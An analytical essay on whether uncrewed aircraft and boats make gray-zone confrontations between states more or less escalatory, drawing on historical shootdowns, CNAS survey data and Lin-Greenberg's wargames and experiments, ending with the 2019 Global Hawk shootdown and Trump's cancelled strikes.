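# Uncrewed craft in gray-zone encounters: what happens when no crew is at risk

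## Gray-zone encounters and what a crew on board changes

States that dispute a stretch of sea or airspace often harass each other's ships and aircraft without going to war, and a growing share of the craft involved are uncrewed. Scholars disagree about whether this makes the confrontations safer. Two shootdowns on Turkey's border with Syria in autumn 2015 illustrate the disagreement.

On 16 October, Turkish fighter jets destroyed a drone that had entered Turkish airspace and, according to the Turkish military, stayed on course despite three warnings. On 24 November, Turkish F-16s shot down a Russian Su-24 attack aircraft with two men aboard. In *Wargame of Drones*, the MIT political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022) writes that Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone and did not visibly retaliate, but bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria after losing the jet.

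The evidence on the jet is good. Turkey told the UN Security Council that the plane had spent 17 seconds in its airspace, while Vladimir Putin said the missile had hit it a kilometre inside Syria. Syrian rebels fired on the two airmen as they parachuted down. The pilot died, and so did a marine on the rescue mission. Within days, Russia had moved S-400 anti-aircraft missiles to its Syrian air base, banned charter flights to Turkey and ordered limits on Turkish imports, according to BBC News' *Turkey's downing of Russian warplane* (2015). In *Russian Airstrikes in Syria* (2015), written for the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, Casagrande found that the bombing shifted towards the Turkish border, with at least six rounds of strikes on aid convoys. Russia's defence ministry denied hitting the trucks, EA WorldView (2015) reported. Russia responded harshly in Syria and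 on trade, but it did not bomb Turkey.

The drone half of the comparison is weaker because Russia denied losing a drone. An American official said the drone was Russian, but a Russian general insisted that every Russian drone was either at work or at its base, according to The Durango Herald's *Turkey shoots down drone*, an Associated Press report. Three days later the Turkish prime minister, Ahmet Davutoglu, said that the drone was Russian-made but might have belonged to the Syrian government or a Kurdish militia, as Pamuk and Butler (2015) reported for Reuters in *Turkish PM Davutoglu says downed drone was Russian-made*. If Moscow was telling the truth, there was no restraint to explain. If it was lying, it could do so more easily because a wrecked machine is far easier for a government to disown than a dead airman. The incidents also differed in more than the crew, so they illustrate an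 idea about drones without testing it. The jet was on a bombing run when Turkey hit it, and rebel fire killed the pilot after he ejected.

### Gray zone, harassment, drone

The gray zone is coercion between states that goes beyond ordinary diplomacy but stays below armed conflict. In *Caught in the Undertow*, a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study, Baker (2025) argues that governments choose it because they expect to gain from it with acceptable consequences, and that they tend to continue for as long as they can absorb those consequences. Harassment is its physical form and includes shadowing, crowding, blocking and sometimes ramming another state's craft.

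Harassment can kill even when nobody fires. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter was making dangerous manoeuvres around an American EP-3E reconnaissance plane off Hainan Island when the two collided. The Chinese pilot ejected and was never found. The damaged American plane landed at a Chinese airfield with 24 people aboard, and China sent the crew home ten days later.

An uncrewed system, or drone, is an aircraft, ship or submersible with nobody on board. The American MQ-1 Predator is an uncrewed aircraft. Uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) include the explosive boats that Ukraine sends against Russian ships in the Black Sea. Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) include the REMUS 600, which American forces launched in a 2018 exercise in the Baltic.

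No one can tell who controls a craft just from its empty hull or cockpit. People control remotely piloted craft from a distance. Crews on the ground fly the Predator, and operators on shore steer the Ukrainian boats. An autonomous craft chooses its own actions within limits that people set beforehand. The REMUS comes closer to this because radio barely penetrates seawater, so the vehicle must complete its mission without a pilot, although people still plan that mission. Some older drones flew a preprogrammed course automatically, without choosing their actions.

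Most of the drones in gray-zone incidents so far had remote pilots. The one over Turkey probably did too, since the press wrote of its "operators", but the Turkish military did not explain how it had passed its warnings to them. Warnings are less reliable against drones. A pilot in a cockpit can see a fighter pull alongside and has good reason to turn away, but *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics*, a 2018 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a remote pilot may not see the fighter or may not feel threatened, which leaves the defender with few options short of opening fire.

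### How a confrontation climbs

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or geographical spread of a confrontation. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described it as a 44-rung ladder from a diplomatic quarrel to all-out nuclear war. A state can escalate by hitting harder (vertical escalation) or by hitting somewhere else (horizontal escalation). After losing its jet, Russia did some of each, bringing new missiles into Syria and moving its bombing to the border.

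The ladder makes escalation look like one party's decision, a view that later writers corrected. Drawing on their work, Lin-Greenberg describes escalation as a chain of actions and reactions in which each government responds to what it thinks the other has just done, and it may be wrong. In December 2017 an unarmed Indian drone drifted over the disputed border with China after a technical fault. China protested that India had invaded its airspace, although India had lost control of the drone, and diplomats then settled the matter. Woodhams and Borrie cite the case among several in which drones raised tensions in *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute. They think the risk of unintended escalation is highest near disputed territory, on land and at sea.

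The economist Thomas Schelling explained which actions draw a stronger reaction in terms of thresholds, lines that "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". A fighter that fires a shot after repeated close passes crosses such a line, while another close pass would not. Lin-Greenberg relies most on the "saliency criterion" of Richard Smoke, who wrote on escalation in the 1970s. Under this criterion, an attack has to stand out enough for the victim's leaders to feel that it warrants a tougher response. Lin-Greenberg suggests that shooting down a drone may not meet it. Several practitioners in the CSIS discussions made a related point, describing drones as a possible "new rung" on the escalation ladder, something a government can use or attack without going as far as it would with a crewed aircraft.

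### The casualty threshold

In a gray-zone encounter, governments watch most closely for deaths. The casualty threshold, or casualty firebreak, is the point at which deaths or captures make a government treat an incident as grounds for force. It restrains both parties, in different ways.

When a crew is killed, the victim state's leaders feel obliged to respond. Lin-Greenberg identifies two motives. Leaders want to weaken the attacker so that it cannot do the same again, and they fear for their reputation if they let the attack pass. They may also be angry, which makes people more willing to take risks to punish the attacker. The capture of a crew member can cause as much trouble as a death. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Gary Powers, and the uproar wrecked a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev. Lin-Greenberg said in MIT News' *How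 drones are altering contemporary warfare* that the summit would very likely have gone ahead had the plane been a drone. That is a guess, and Khrushchev would still have had wreckage to show the press.

Fear of crossing this threshold restrains the harasser. A captain who wants to frighten a rival's patrol boat off a reef does not want to drown its crew, because their deaths may provoke a naval response. The harasser's own people are also at risk, as the loss of a Chinese pilot in 2001 shows. If the target has no crew, much of the reason for this caution disappears. Most participants in the CSIS study initially insisted that they would respond to an attack on a drone exactly as they would to one on a crewed aircraft. American policy implies the same, since it counts military drones as military aircraft. Differences emerged as the participants talked. For instance, they largely agreed that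 a naval commander in international waters would fire sooner on a threatening drone than on a threatening crewed plane.

The risk depends on which craft is uncrewed. When a crewed fighter flies dangerously close to a drone, only the fighter pilot can die. When a drone boat rushes a crewed ship, the harasser risks no one, but the ship's sailors are in as much danger as they would be from a crewed boat, and their government will feel the same obligation to respond if they die.

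### Thirty-one deaths and no strike

Even so, deaths do not oblige a government to strike back. On 15 April 1969, two North Korean MiG-21 fighters took off to meet an unarmed American EC-121 that was collecting radio and radar signals off the North Korean coast. Its crew had orders to stay at least 50 nautical miles out, and one of the MiGs shot it down about 80 miles from the coast. All 31 people on board died, roughly twice the usual crew, because the Navy had added trainees. North Korea called the attack a "brilliant achievement" and promised "hundredfold revenge" for any retaliation.

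Nixon was three months into his presidency when North Korea shot down an American EC-121 in 1969, and he had strong political reasons to retaliate. North Korea had seized an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, the year before, and he had declared that there would be no more Pueblos. Members of Congress called on him to avenge the dead, according to The National Interest's *In 1969, North Korea Shot Down a U.S. Airplane* (2017). The Navy sent a task force with three attack carriers and a battleship into the Sea of Japan. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The EC-121 “Deep Sea 129” Shootdown*, the United States then did nothing more than resume reconnaissance flights. The ships began to leave by 26 April.

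Nixon seems to have come close to retaliating. Morton Halperin, then on the National Security Council staff, told KPBS (2010) that Nixon had decided to bomb the air base from which he believed the MiGs had come and had ordered a carrier within range. Nixon then gave a press conference that many in Congress took as a sign of restraint, won wide praise for it, and dropped the plan. This account rests on Halperin's memory four decades later. The declassified papers in Wampler's *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (National Security Archive, 2010) point more to fear of a second Korean war. The Pentagon could not offer a limited strike that ruled out a North Korean counterattack, and Seoul was within range of North Korean guns. The United States was also losing more than 500 servicemen a month in Vietnam.

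So crossing the casualty threshold does not automatically lead to retaliation. The deaths brought Nixon close to ordering an airstrike, but the likely consequences of going further deterred him. Other Cold War incidents followed a similar pattern. American and Soviet aircraft fired on each other repeatedly, sometimes with loss of life, and the two governments responded locally or not at all. But the deaths in 1969 did affect American planning. By that summer the Pentagon had a list of nearly 25 military options against North Korea, some of them nuclear, and Kissinger judged that after another such attack Nixon would either do nothing or choose something near the extreme end.

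The United States also turned to uncrewed aircraft. After the loss of the EC-121, Teledyne-Ryan developed the AQM-34Q, a jet drone that flew either a preprogrammed course or under remote control. These drones flew 268 missions near North Korea from February 1970 to June 1973, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Teledyne-Ryan AQM-34Q Combat Dawn Firebee*. That is between six and seven a month, compared with the two or three EC-121 flights the Navy had been sending. The comparison is rough, since the Air Force also flew crewed missions in the area, but it fits what one would expect when a government no longer has to worry about losing 31 people.

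### Two opposed predictions

Some scholars expect drones to make conflict more common. Lin-Greenberg traces this view to the political scientists Robert Jervis and Stephen Van Evera, whose work suggests that states start more fights when technology reduces what they stand to lose. John Kaag and Sarah Kreps applied this reasoning to drones in 2014, arguing that leaders can resort to force more easily when a weapon seems to involve no loss for its user. The difference in price matters a little, since a crewed MC-12 reconnaissance plane costs about $17 million and a comparable Predator just over $4 million, but the absence of a pilot who could be killed or held for ransom matters more.

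American flight records give this some support. Total hours flown by surveillance aircraft rose about ninefold between 2002 and 2016, while crewed hours hardly changed, so drones added to crewed flights rather than replacing them. Much of that flying was for counterterrorism campaigns, however, so it is better evidence of how readily a military uses cheap aircraft than of how readily it will provoke a rival state.

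Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones fly more often, but argues that states retaliate less when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. He calls this remote-controlled restraint. He reasons that losing a drone leaves less harm to prevent next time and less to be angry about, and that the government can deny the drone was its own. He tested the argument by giving military officers the same shootdown scenario with and without a crew on board. *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg 2025) makes the broader claim that drone operations are less likely than crewed ones to grow into wider conflicts.

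He admits that a state that keeps losing drones may lose patience, and that one with a small fleet may lose it sooner. He also admits a more awkward problem. If shooting down a drone brings little punishment, rivals will shoot down more of them, so the restraint that makes each incident milder also helps make incidents more frequent.

The CSIS brief describes a harder case, in which an Iranian drone flew from a base in Syria into Israeli airspace in February 2018. Israel shot it down, said it had been armed, and sent jets to bomb the base. Syrian missiles brought down one of the jets, whose two crewmen ejected and survived, and Israel attacked another twelve targets. This does not strictly refute Lin-Greenberg's claim, which concerns the state that *loses* a drone, because the larger retaliation came from the state whose airspace the drone had entered. But it shows that an incident that begins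 with an uncrewed aircraft can put people at risk within hours, and Iran might never have sent a crewed plane on that flight.

Both predictions can be true, since one is about how many encounters there are and the other about how badly each goes. The overall effect depends on whether drones add more dangerous moments than they defuse. Amer Alnajar, reviewing the 2025 book, fairly criticizes Lin-Greenberg for never combining "more frequent" and "less escalatory" into a verdict on overall violence. Any such verdict would need a count of uneventful flights as well as shootdowns.

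## Experiments on shooting down drones and crewed aircraft

The two shootdowns on Turkey's border differed in too many ways to show what difference a crew made. An experiment can isolate that difference. Researchers describe the same incident to two groups, tell one that the aircraft was a drone and the other that it had a crew, and compare what each group would do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, did this with a survey in 2016, and Lin-Greenberg has done it since 2017 with wargames and surveys. Remote pilots flew the drones in Lin-Greenberg's scenarios, while CNAS asked about "unmanned military drones" without specifying who or what controlled them.

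### The 2016 survey

*Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017) reports on three groups of respondents. CNAS recruited 259 Americans and 263 Indians through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, whose workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the general population. It recruited another 656 people, whom it calls experts, through email, the web and social media. The label is loose, since these people simply answered an online invitation, but 48% of them had served in the armed forces and 46% had worked with drones.

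Half of each group read about drones and the other half about crewed aircraft. In the questionnaire CNAS published, respondents imagined that their own country or a close ally was in an important territorial dispute, then gave their opinion of three military proposals. The first was to send aircraft into the disputed territory, with a 50% chance that the other country would shoot them down. The second was to shoot down aircraft the other country had sent there. In the third, the other country had already shot down one of their country's aircraft, and the military proposed shooting down the next military plane it flew into the territory, crewed or not.

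Among the American public, 72% approved of shooting down an intruding drone, compared with 45% for a crewed aircraft. After a loss on their own side, however, 23% would retaliate for a drone, compared with 64% for a crewed aircraft.

The wording of the third question probably exaggerates the second gap, because the next plane might have a pilot in it. Respondents who would have supported shooting down a drone in return for a drone, but thought it wrong to kill a person over a machine, could only disapprove. For respondents whose scenario involved the loss of a crewed aircraft, the same proposal roughly matched the attack. The 23% therefore measures support for a response that could be much harsher than the attack that provoked it, and support for a matching response may well have been higher.

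The Indian answers were different. Indians were significantly more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into the disputed territory. Their answers on shooting down aircraft and on retaliating differed in the same direction as the Americans' did, but not significantly. With only about 130 people answering each version, the survey could easily have missed a real difference of moderate size. Indians were also substantially more willing than either of the other groups to retaliate for a lost drone. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the long dispute with Pakistan over Kashmir has made Indians more used to cross-border violence, but the survey did not test that explanation. Still, of the three groups, Indians come closest to a public that lives with this kind of confrontation, and they showed the least sign of remote-controlled restraint.

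The 102 experts from outside the United States answered much as the American experts did, so being foreign does not seem to have mattered. However, people who respond to a Washington think tank may think alike wherever they live.

Among CNAS's pooled respondents, those who had served in the military were more willing than others to retaliate when a drone was shot down, but no more willing when a crewed aircraft was. The authors think military people are more inclined to regard the attack itself as hostile, even if nobody dies. If so, surveys of the general public will underestimate how strongly a government's military advisers would react to the loss of a drone.

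### Two figures for willingness to deploy

Published figures for the first question conflict. Horowitz and colleagues write that almost 52% of the American public would deploy drones and that this "dropped by 10 percent" for crewed aircraft, which makes 42%. *Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a news item from AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, gives almost 70% for drones and 38% for crewed aircraft. It does not identify the sample.

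AFCEA reports that 71% would shoot down a drone and 58% a crewed aircraft, and that 23% would retaliate for the loss of a drone and 67% for the loss of a crewed aircraft. These figures most likely describe the experts, because CNAS reports that the experts' answers on retaliation were extremely close to those of the American public, which were 23% and 64%. Indian respondents are very unlikely to be included, because their greater willingness to retaliate for a drone would have raised the 23%.

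The other pair describes the American public, but the 42% looks like a mistake. CNAS writes that the gap between drones and crewed aircraft on this question was larger among the American public than in either of the other groups, and among the experts it was 32 points. CNAS also calls the 27-point gap on shooting down "much smaller" than the gap on deploying. A ten-point gap fits neither statement, and it would not be statistically significant in a sample of this size, although CNAS reports that the gap was. The simplest explanation is a misprint: support dropped *to* 10%, not by 10 points. This is an inference from the surrounding text, but it removes all the contradictions.

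That one word changes what we can conclude from the survey about drones and war. An incident leads to retaliation only if one country sends an aircraft, the other shoots it down, and the first hits back. Multiplying the approval rates for these three steps within one sample gives a crude score for the whole sequence.

| Sample and aircraft | Deploy | Shoot down | Retaliate | All three multiplied |
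|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public, drone | 52% | 72% | 23% | 8.6% |
| American public, crewed, as printed | 42% | 45% | 64% | 12.1% |
| American public, crewed, if a misprint | 10% | 45% | 64% | 2.9% |
| Experts (probable), drone | 70% | 71% | 23% | 11.4% |
| Experts (probable), crewed | 38% | 58% | 67% | 14.8% |

Drones are the safer choice if the American figures are correct as printed. If the 42% is a misprint for 10%, drones are about three times as likely as crewed aircraft to end in retaliation, because the public would hardly ever have sent a crew. The experts' figures slightly favour drones.

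If we leave out the first step and consider only aircraft already in the air, the American answers give a score of 17% for a drone and 29% for a crewed aircraft. Each drone flight is less dangerous, so drones raise the total risk only if countries send them more than about 1.7 times as often as they would have sent crews, or about 2.4 times using the experts' answers. The ninefold growth in American surveillance flying far exceeds both ratios, although much of it was for counterterrorism.

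These scores measure approval of a proposal in an online questionnaire, not the probability that a government would order a shootdown, and governments often decline to do what most of their citizens would accept. The multiplication also treats the three answers as independent, though a hawkish respondent probably approved of all three, and it uses Americans' answers in place of those of the foreign government that decides whether to shoot. It can show only that the result depends on how many extra flights drones cause.

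*Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017), the final paper of the same CNAS project, compared the survey with recent events. Syria had reportedly shot down an American Predator in 2015, and in 2016 Pakistan shot down a small quadcopter over Kashmir, though India denied owning the drone. Neither these incidents nor the Turkish one led to retaliation. But the paper warned that states were still working out how to treat each other's drones, which left room for miscalculation where several governments claim the same airspace. It urged the White House and the Pentagon to run wargames on drones in gray-zone conflicts.

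### Seven teams in Dakastan

Lin-Greenberg ran wargames of this kind that autumn for his doctoral research. As he explains in *Game of Drones* (2019), he held them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard with seven teams, made up of 28 people with military experience. Each team played a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had half an hour to draft a response for a senior commander. Half of the players had worked in air defence or with drones. Note-takers recorded the discussions and interviewed every team afterwards.

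The scenario used two invented countries so that officers could talk freely without revealing real war plans. Dakastan, an American ally that hosts an American air base, disputes a border region with its autocratic neighbour, Katunia. Forces backed by Katunia have been attacking Dakastan more and more often. A Katunian missile then brings down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage lands in Katunia. Nobody played Katunia. Four teams learned that the plane was an MQ-1 Predator, a drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a crewed aircraft that does similar work, and that the four Americans aboard had died.

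Lin-Greenberg reports that all three MC-12 teams recommended military strikes, but none of the four Predator teams did. One Predator team wanted diplomats to condemn the attack and moved later flights away from the border. Another would have gone to the United Nations, threatened sanctions, sent fighters to escort the next drones and promised to use force if Katunia fired again. The third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth chose a show of force near the disputed region. These responses were mild, but the fighter escorts would have put American pilots within range of the kind of missile that had just destroyed the drone.

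One MC-12 team chose to bomb Katunian military hangars, and another chose to hit a single missile launcher from the Dakastani side of the border. The third would have struck any forces that blocked recovery of the bodies. Two of the three teams were prepared to send troops into Katunia to recover the remains. Most Predator teams thought retrieving the wreckage was not worth the risk.

If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes anyway, all three would be MC-12 teams by chance once in 35 times, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams from seven. That looks like decent evidence that the aircraft mattered, but it depends on how individual teams are counted. In his dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), Lin-Greenberg writes that the third MC-12 team "held off" on punitive strikes and planned only to protect the recovery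 mission. If that team does not count as retaliating, the probability rises to one in seven. One of the Predator teams at first agreed to destroy the missile site, then settled for the show of force. Had it kept to its first decision, with all three MC-12 teams still counted as retaliating, the probability would have been about one in nine.

The assignment was not entirely random, either. Four people turned up at one session without registering, and Lin-Greenberg made them a team of their own. He says that seven teams are too few for statistical proof, and he values the games mainly for the reasons players gave for their decisions.

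### What the players said

Lin-Greenberg distinguishes emotional reasons (anger and the wish to punish) from instrumental ones (the wish to prevent the next attack, protect a reputation or contain the crisis).

The Predator teams joked and showed no anger. One joke was "Where do you bury the survivors?" and another was "Send them a bill for the MQ-1". One player suggested that Katunia was doing the Americans a favour by speeding up the retirement of old drones. The MC-12 teams spoke much more harshly. An Army colonel said "The gloves are off", and an Air Force officer called fetching the bodies "an automatic choice". Still, the note-takers recorded a wish to punish Katunia on only two of the three MC-12 teams, and nobody spoke of reprisal or vengeance. Lin-Greenberg thinks that training in the laws of war may have discouraged such language. Angry talk also did not reliably predict what a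 team would do. The officer who said "If they shot down our service members, we retaliate" was on the team that held off on punitive strikes.

The instrumental reasons took up more of the discussion. All three MC-12 teams wanted to reduce Katunia's ability to shoot down more aircraft, but no Predator team did. All four Predator teams and two of the MC-12 teams worried that retaliating would lead to a larger conflict. Because of this worry, those two MC-12 teams looked for targets they could strike while killing few Katunians.

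Three of the four Predator teams raised the subject of looking weak, as did two of the three MC-12 teams, contrary to Lin-Greenberg's prediction that players who lost a drone would care little about it. Both kinds of team thought they had to respond to the attack, but they differed over how much force the response needed. One Predator team liked its show of force because it was "a good way to do something but refuse to escalate".

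The players on the MC-12 team that chose the single launcher disagreed sharply. A cyber operations officer wanted to move forces into position first and use weapons only if Katunia continued. An aviator wanted to strike the launcher immediately. An Army officer thought that too weak and proposed destroying a whole company of missile sites or a command centre. The team chose the aviator's option. With teams this small, a single player who was more cautious or more senior could have changed the outcome, which is another reason not to give the count of teams much weight.

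### The fate of the pilot

All four people aboard the MC-12 died in the games, so the games could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew's deaths. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers. In the scenario, a rival power had shot down an American aircraft, either a drone or a crewed plane whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose one of five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of the crewed plane, even when the pilot had been rescued.

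The dissertation gives detailed figures for a version with 78 officers, who read about either a U-2 or a Global Hawk, a large high-altitude drone, flying in international airspace. Twelve of 21 officers chose the airstrike when the pilot died, five of 19 when the rival held the pilot prisoner, six of 19 when American forces had rescued the pilot, and four of 19 when the aircraft was the Global Hawk. If a show of force also counts as a military response, the numbers are 17 of 21 for a dead pilot, 13 of 19 for a captured one, 10 of 19 for a rescued one and seven of 19 for the drone. The rescued-pilot and drone groups therefore differed by two officers on the first measure and three on the second.

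A larger survey of 1,609 members of the American public shows that gap more clearly. Against a militarily weak rival, 30% wanted an airstrike if the pilot had died, 17% if American forces had rescued the pilot and 10% if the rival had shot down a drone. Against a strong rival, the figures were 24%, 15% and 6%. A crew on board made people respond more harshly even when nobody died, and it mattered more than the rival's strength. Many respondents, including one who wrote "No Blood, No Foul", thought that too little was at stake when a drone was lost.

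The officers took the loss of a drone more seriously than the public did. Facing a strong rival, 21% of them chose an airstrike in response to the downing of the Global Hawk, compared with 6% of the public. That was only four of 19 officers, but the difference is consistent with the CNAS finding that military service made people more willing to retaliate for a drone. Lin-Greenberg's public survey, however, found no significant effect of military service. An Air Force lieutenant colonel wrote that whether the plane had a crew "should be immaterial to the policy response", and the practitioners in the CSIS study initially said much the same.

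Officers who read about a Global Hawk, a much more capable drone than the ageing Predator in the wargames, were still more restrained than those whose scenario involved losing a pilot, though not unanimously. This also answers the objection that the wargame teams may have reacted mildly because the Predator, which one player called "a mostly disposable asset", was cheap and old.

### Shooting first

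Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, combines the wargames, seven survey experiments and histories of American and Israeli drone use. It gives three reasons why drone operations should escalate less. Drones gather intelligence that can head off a crisis or keep the response measured. A drone attack offends the target state's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft would. Governments also retaliate less forcefully when they lose a drone, and the shootdown experiments bear on this third reason.

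Other experiments examine the earlier decision whether to fire at an intruder. Lin-Greenberg asked officers to imagine an attack aircraft approaching a coalition base in the Middle East. Similar aircraft had come near the base five times that week, but this one was closer and was not answering the radio. For 39 officers it was a Su-25, a crewed attack jet, and for another 39 it was a Shahed 129, a remotely piloted Iranian drone. He asked each officer for the highest level of response they would consider appropriate. Twenty chose shooting down the drone, and four chose shooting down the jet. For the jet, 32 of the 39 would go no further than sending fighters to intercept it. In a separate sample of 303 members of the public, 36% would shoot down the drone and 9% the jet.

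Some officers thought destroying a drone was less likely to provoke a response because it sends a message without killing anyone. Another reason is that officers more often saw the drone as hostile, although both aircraft behaved in exactly the same way. Of those who read about the drone, 59% cited hostile intent or the need for defence, compared with 36% of those who read about the jet. One officer suggested that the Su-25 might "be having radio problems", and teams facing a Su-25 in a parallel wargame wondered whether the pilot was lost or trying to defect. Defenders looked for innocent explanations when the aircraft had a pilot, although drones also go astray, as the Indian one did over the Chinese border in 2017.

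In Lin-Greenberg's theory, defenders fire more readily at drones because they assume the other government would take the loss as calmly as they would. That assumption may be safe between governments that think like his American officers, but it is riskier if the other country's public resembles the Indian respondents in the CNAS survey. A defender could expect a protest and get a missile strike instead, and firing more readily at drones creates more chances to make that mistake.

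The dissertation also tested willingness to launch missions. Officers and the public both preferred to send drones, all else being equal. But the public was more willing to support crewed aircraft or ground troops that were likely to succeed than a drone that was likely to fail. So drones do not make people willing to approve every mission, and they may not lead to extra flights where a crewed aircraft would do the job much better.

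### Objections and answers

Lin-Greenberg's games cover only one step in the actions and reactions through which a crisis escalates. Nobody played Katunia, so we don't know whether it would have accepted a strike on one launcher or fired at the fighters escorting the next drone. He chose one-sided games because two-sided ones need an umpire, whose judgments could affect the result, and he concedes that his games were less realistic as a result. That choice is reasonable for comparing first responses, but it leaves open whether a mild first response would have ended the crisis.

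The players were also all on the American side, planning for a military with a large drone fleet against a country it could expect to beat. Lin-Greenberg recommends repeating the games with foreign players and civilian officials. He defends using military personnel because they draft the options politicians choose from, and because a staff officer's decision to send a drone instead of a crewed plane can shape a crisis by itself. This defence addresses the lack of civilians better than the lack of foreigners. The best evidence here on foreigners is the Indian survey, which does not support his case.

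Players also know that no one will really die. Lin-Greenberg says that practitioners generally take wargames seriously, and that low stakes, if they have any effect, may make people bolder than they would be in life. If so, the caution of the Predator teams is more convincing, but the same boldness would have inflated the responses of the teams that lost a crewed aircraft. All three of those teams chose strikes after four deaths, while Nixon ordered none after a 1969 shootdown killed 31. Real governments may be more restrained over crewed aircraft than the games suggest, which would make the advantage of drones smaller.

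The experiments avoid one weakness of evidence from real incidents. Sceptics suggest that governments send drones mostly on missions that matter little, so drone losses would look harmless even if the absence of a crew made no difference. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies drones over contested parts of the East and South China Seas and that the United States has sent them to the Baltic. The experiments' design answers the objection better, because every team in a given game had the same mission, rival and border.

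Each experiment concerns the loss of a single aircraft, whereas gray-zone harassment goes on for months or years. Lin-Greenberg cautioned that repeated losses could erode restraint, but he did not test this. The Predator team's response suggests how it might happen, since the team showed restraint over the first drone but threatened force if there was another attack. The experiments also did not test autonomy, which Lin-Greenberg listed among the unanswered questions when he spoke to MIT News.

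Alnajar, who faults the book for reaching no verdict on total violence, also says its policy advice goes further than its evidence supports. Lin-Greenberg concedes that drones narrow the range of settlements that rivals could reach peacefully, but he does not list this among his caveats three pages later, when he suggests reconsidering limits on drone exports. Alnajar notes that the case studies stop in May 2022, so Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 gets a single sentence and Russia's drone bombing of Ukrainian cities falls outside the analysis.

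Lin-Greenberg can answer part of this. His argument concerns crises below the threshold of war, which excludes the bombing of Ukraine, but it is harder to exclude an Iranian attack on a country with which Iran was not yet in open war. According to MIT News, he writes in the book that he is not suggesting that drones prevent war, and that the trends in drone warfare so far yield predictions that are "probabilistic rather than deterministic". But a probabilistic claim about war as a whole needs a rate for every step. His experiments and the CNAS survey give rough rates for how readily people would shoot down a drone and how readily they would avenge one. The claim also needs a rate for how many more flights governments would order because no crew is at risk, but the survey's figure for the American public on this question is probably a misprint.

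## American and Iranian drones shot down in the Middle East, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019 President Donald Trump faced the choice that Lin-Greenberg put to American officers, after Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone near the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf. He prepared to bomb Iran but changed his mind the same evening, partly, he said, because the drone had no crew. From 2023 the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, shot down American drones every few weeks or months. Those shootdowns are a test of whether many small losses add up to a reason for using force. In February 2026 an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone, 25 days before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran.

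### A Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz

The aircraft Iran destroyed was an RQ-4A, a Navy version of the Global Hawk. It cost about $130 million and carried no weapons or defences against missiles. Crews on the ground supervise these aircraft along a planned route and can redirect them in flight, so people were in charge of it even though it did much of its own flying.

An Iranian surface-to-air missile hit the American Global Hawk at 4:05 in the morning on 20 June 2019. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, published coordinates that put the drone 8.3 nautical miles off the Iranian coast, inside the 12-mile limit of Iran's airspace. American commanders published a flight map and an infrared image that put it 17.3 nautical miles out. The two positions are about nine nautical miles apart, which a Global Hawk covers in a couple of minutes. The Pentagon called the shootdown an unprovoked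 attack (Axios, 2019), but a senior official told The New York Times that some in the administration doubted whether the drone had stayed out of Iranian airspace throughout its flight. Russia later backed Iran's version.

Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said that an American P-8 patrol plane with 35 people on board had also entered Iranian airspace, and that his forces could have shot it down but did not. The Pentagon confirmed that a P-8 had been nearby. Two days later Trump said 38 people were on board and called Iran's choice "very wise", according to Iran Watch's *Remarks by President Trump Before Marine One Departure (Excerpts)* (2019).

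If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, Iran spared the P-8 for fear of crossing the casualty threshold and shot down the drone because its loss was less likely to start a war. But Iranian officials also said that the P-8 had heeded their warnings and moved away, while the drone had ignored two. That alone could explain why Iran fired only at the drone. Even so, the P-8 may have turned away because it had a crew on board.

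### The cancelled strikes

About sixteen hours after the shootdown, Trump took questions in Washington beside the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau. He said that Iran had made a very big mistake and that the United States would not stand for it. He also guessed that somebody "loose and stupid" had fired without proper authority. He pointed out that nobody had been in the drone and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference", according to the White House transcript.

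That evening the military was ready to strike three sites, a mix of Iranian radars and missile batteries, but Trump called it off. He tweeted the next morning that he had asked how many people would die and that a general had told him 150. He said he had stopped the attack ten minutes before it was due because it was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

Accounts differ on whether Trump approved strikes on Iran over the downed drone before calling them off. The New York Times reported that he ordered the strikes and then withdrew the order. DW reported that Trump told NBC he had not given final approval and that no planes were in the air. John Bolton, then his national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that Trump agreed to the strikes before backing out, according to The Nation's *John Bolton Is a Terrorist in Pinstripes*, a hostile review that quotes the memoir at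 length. Bolton told The Daily Beast in 2026 that the mission had already been partly under way. Bolton wanted the strikes and resented losing them, but two separate accounts of an approval are more convincing than a denial from the man who reversed himself, so Trump probably did approve an attack over a drone he knew had no crew.

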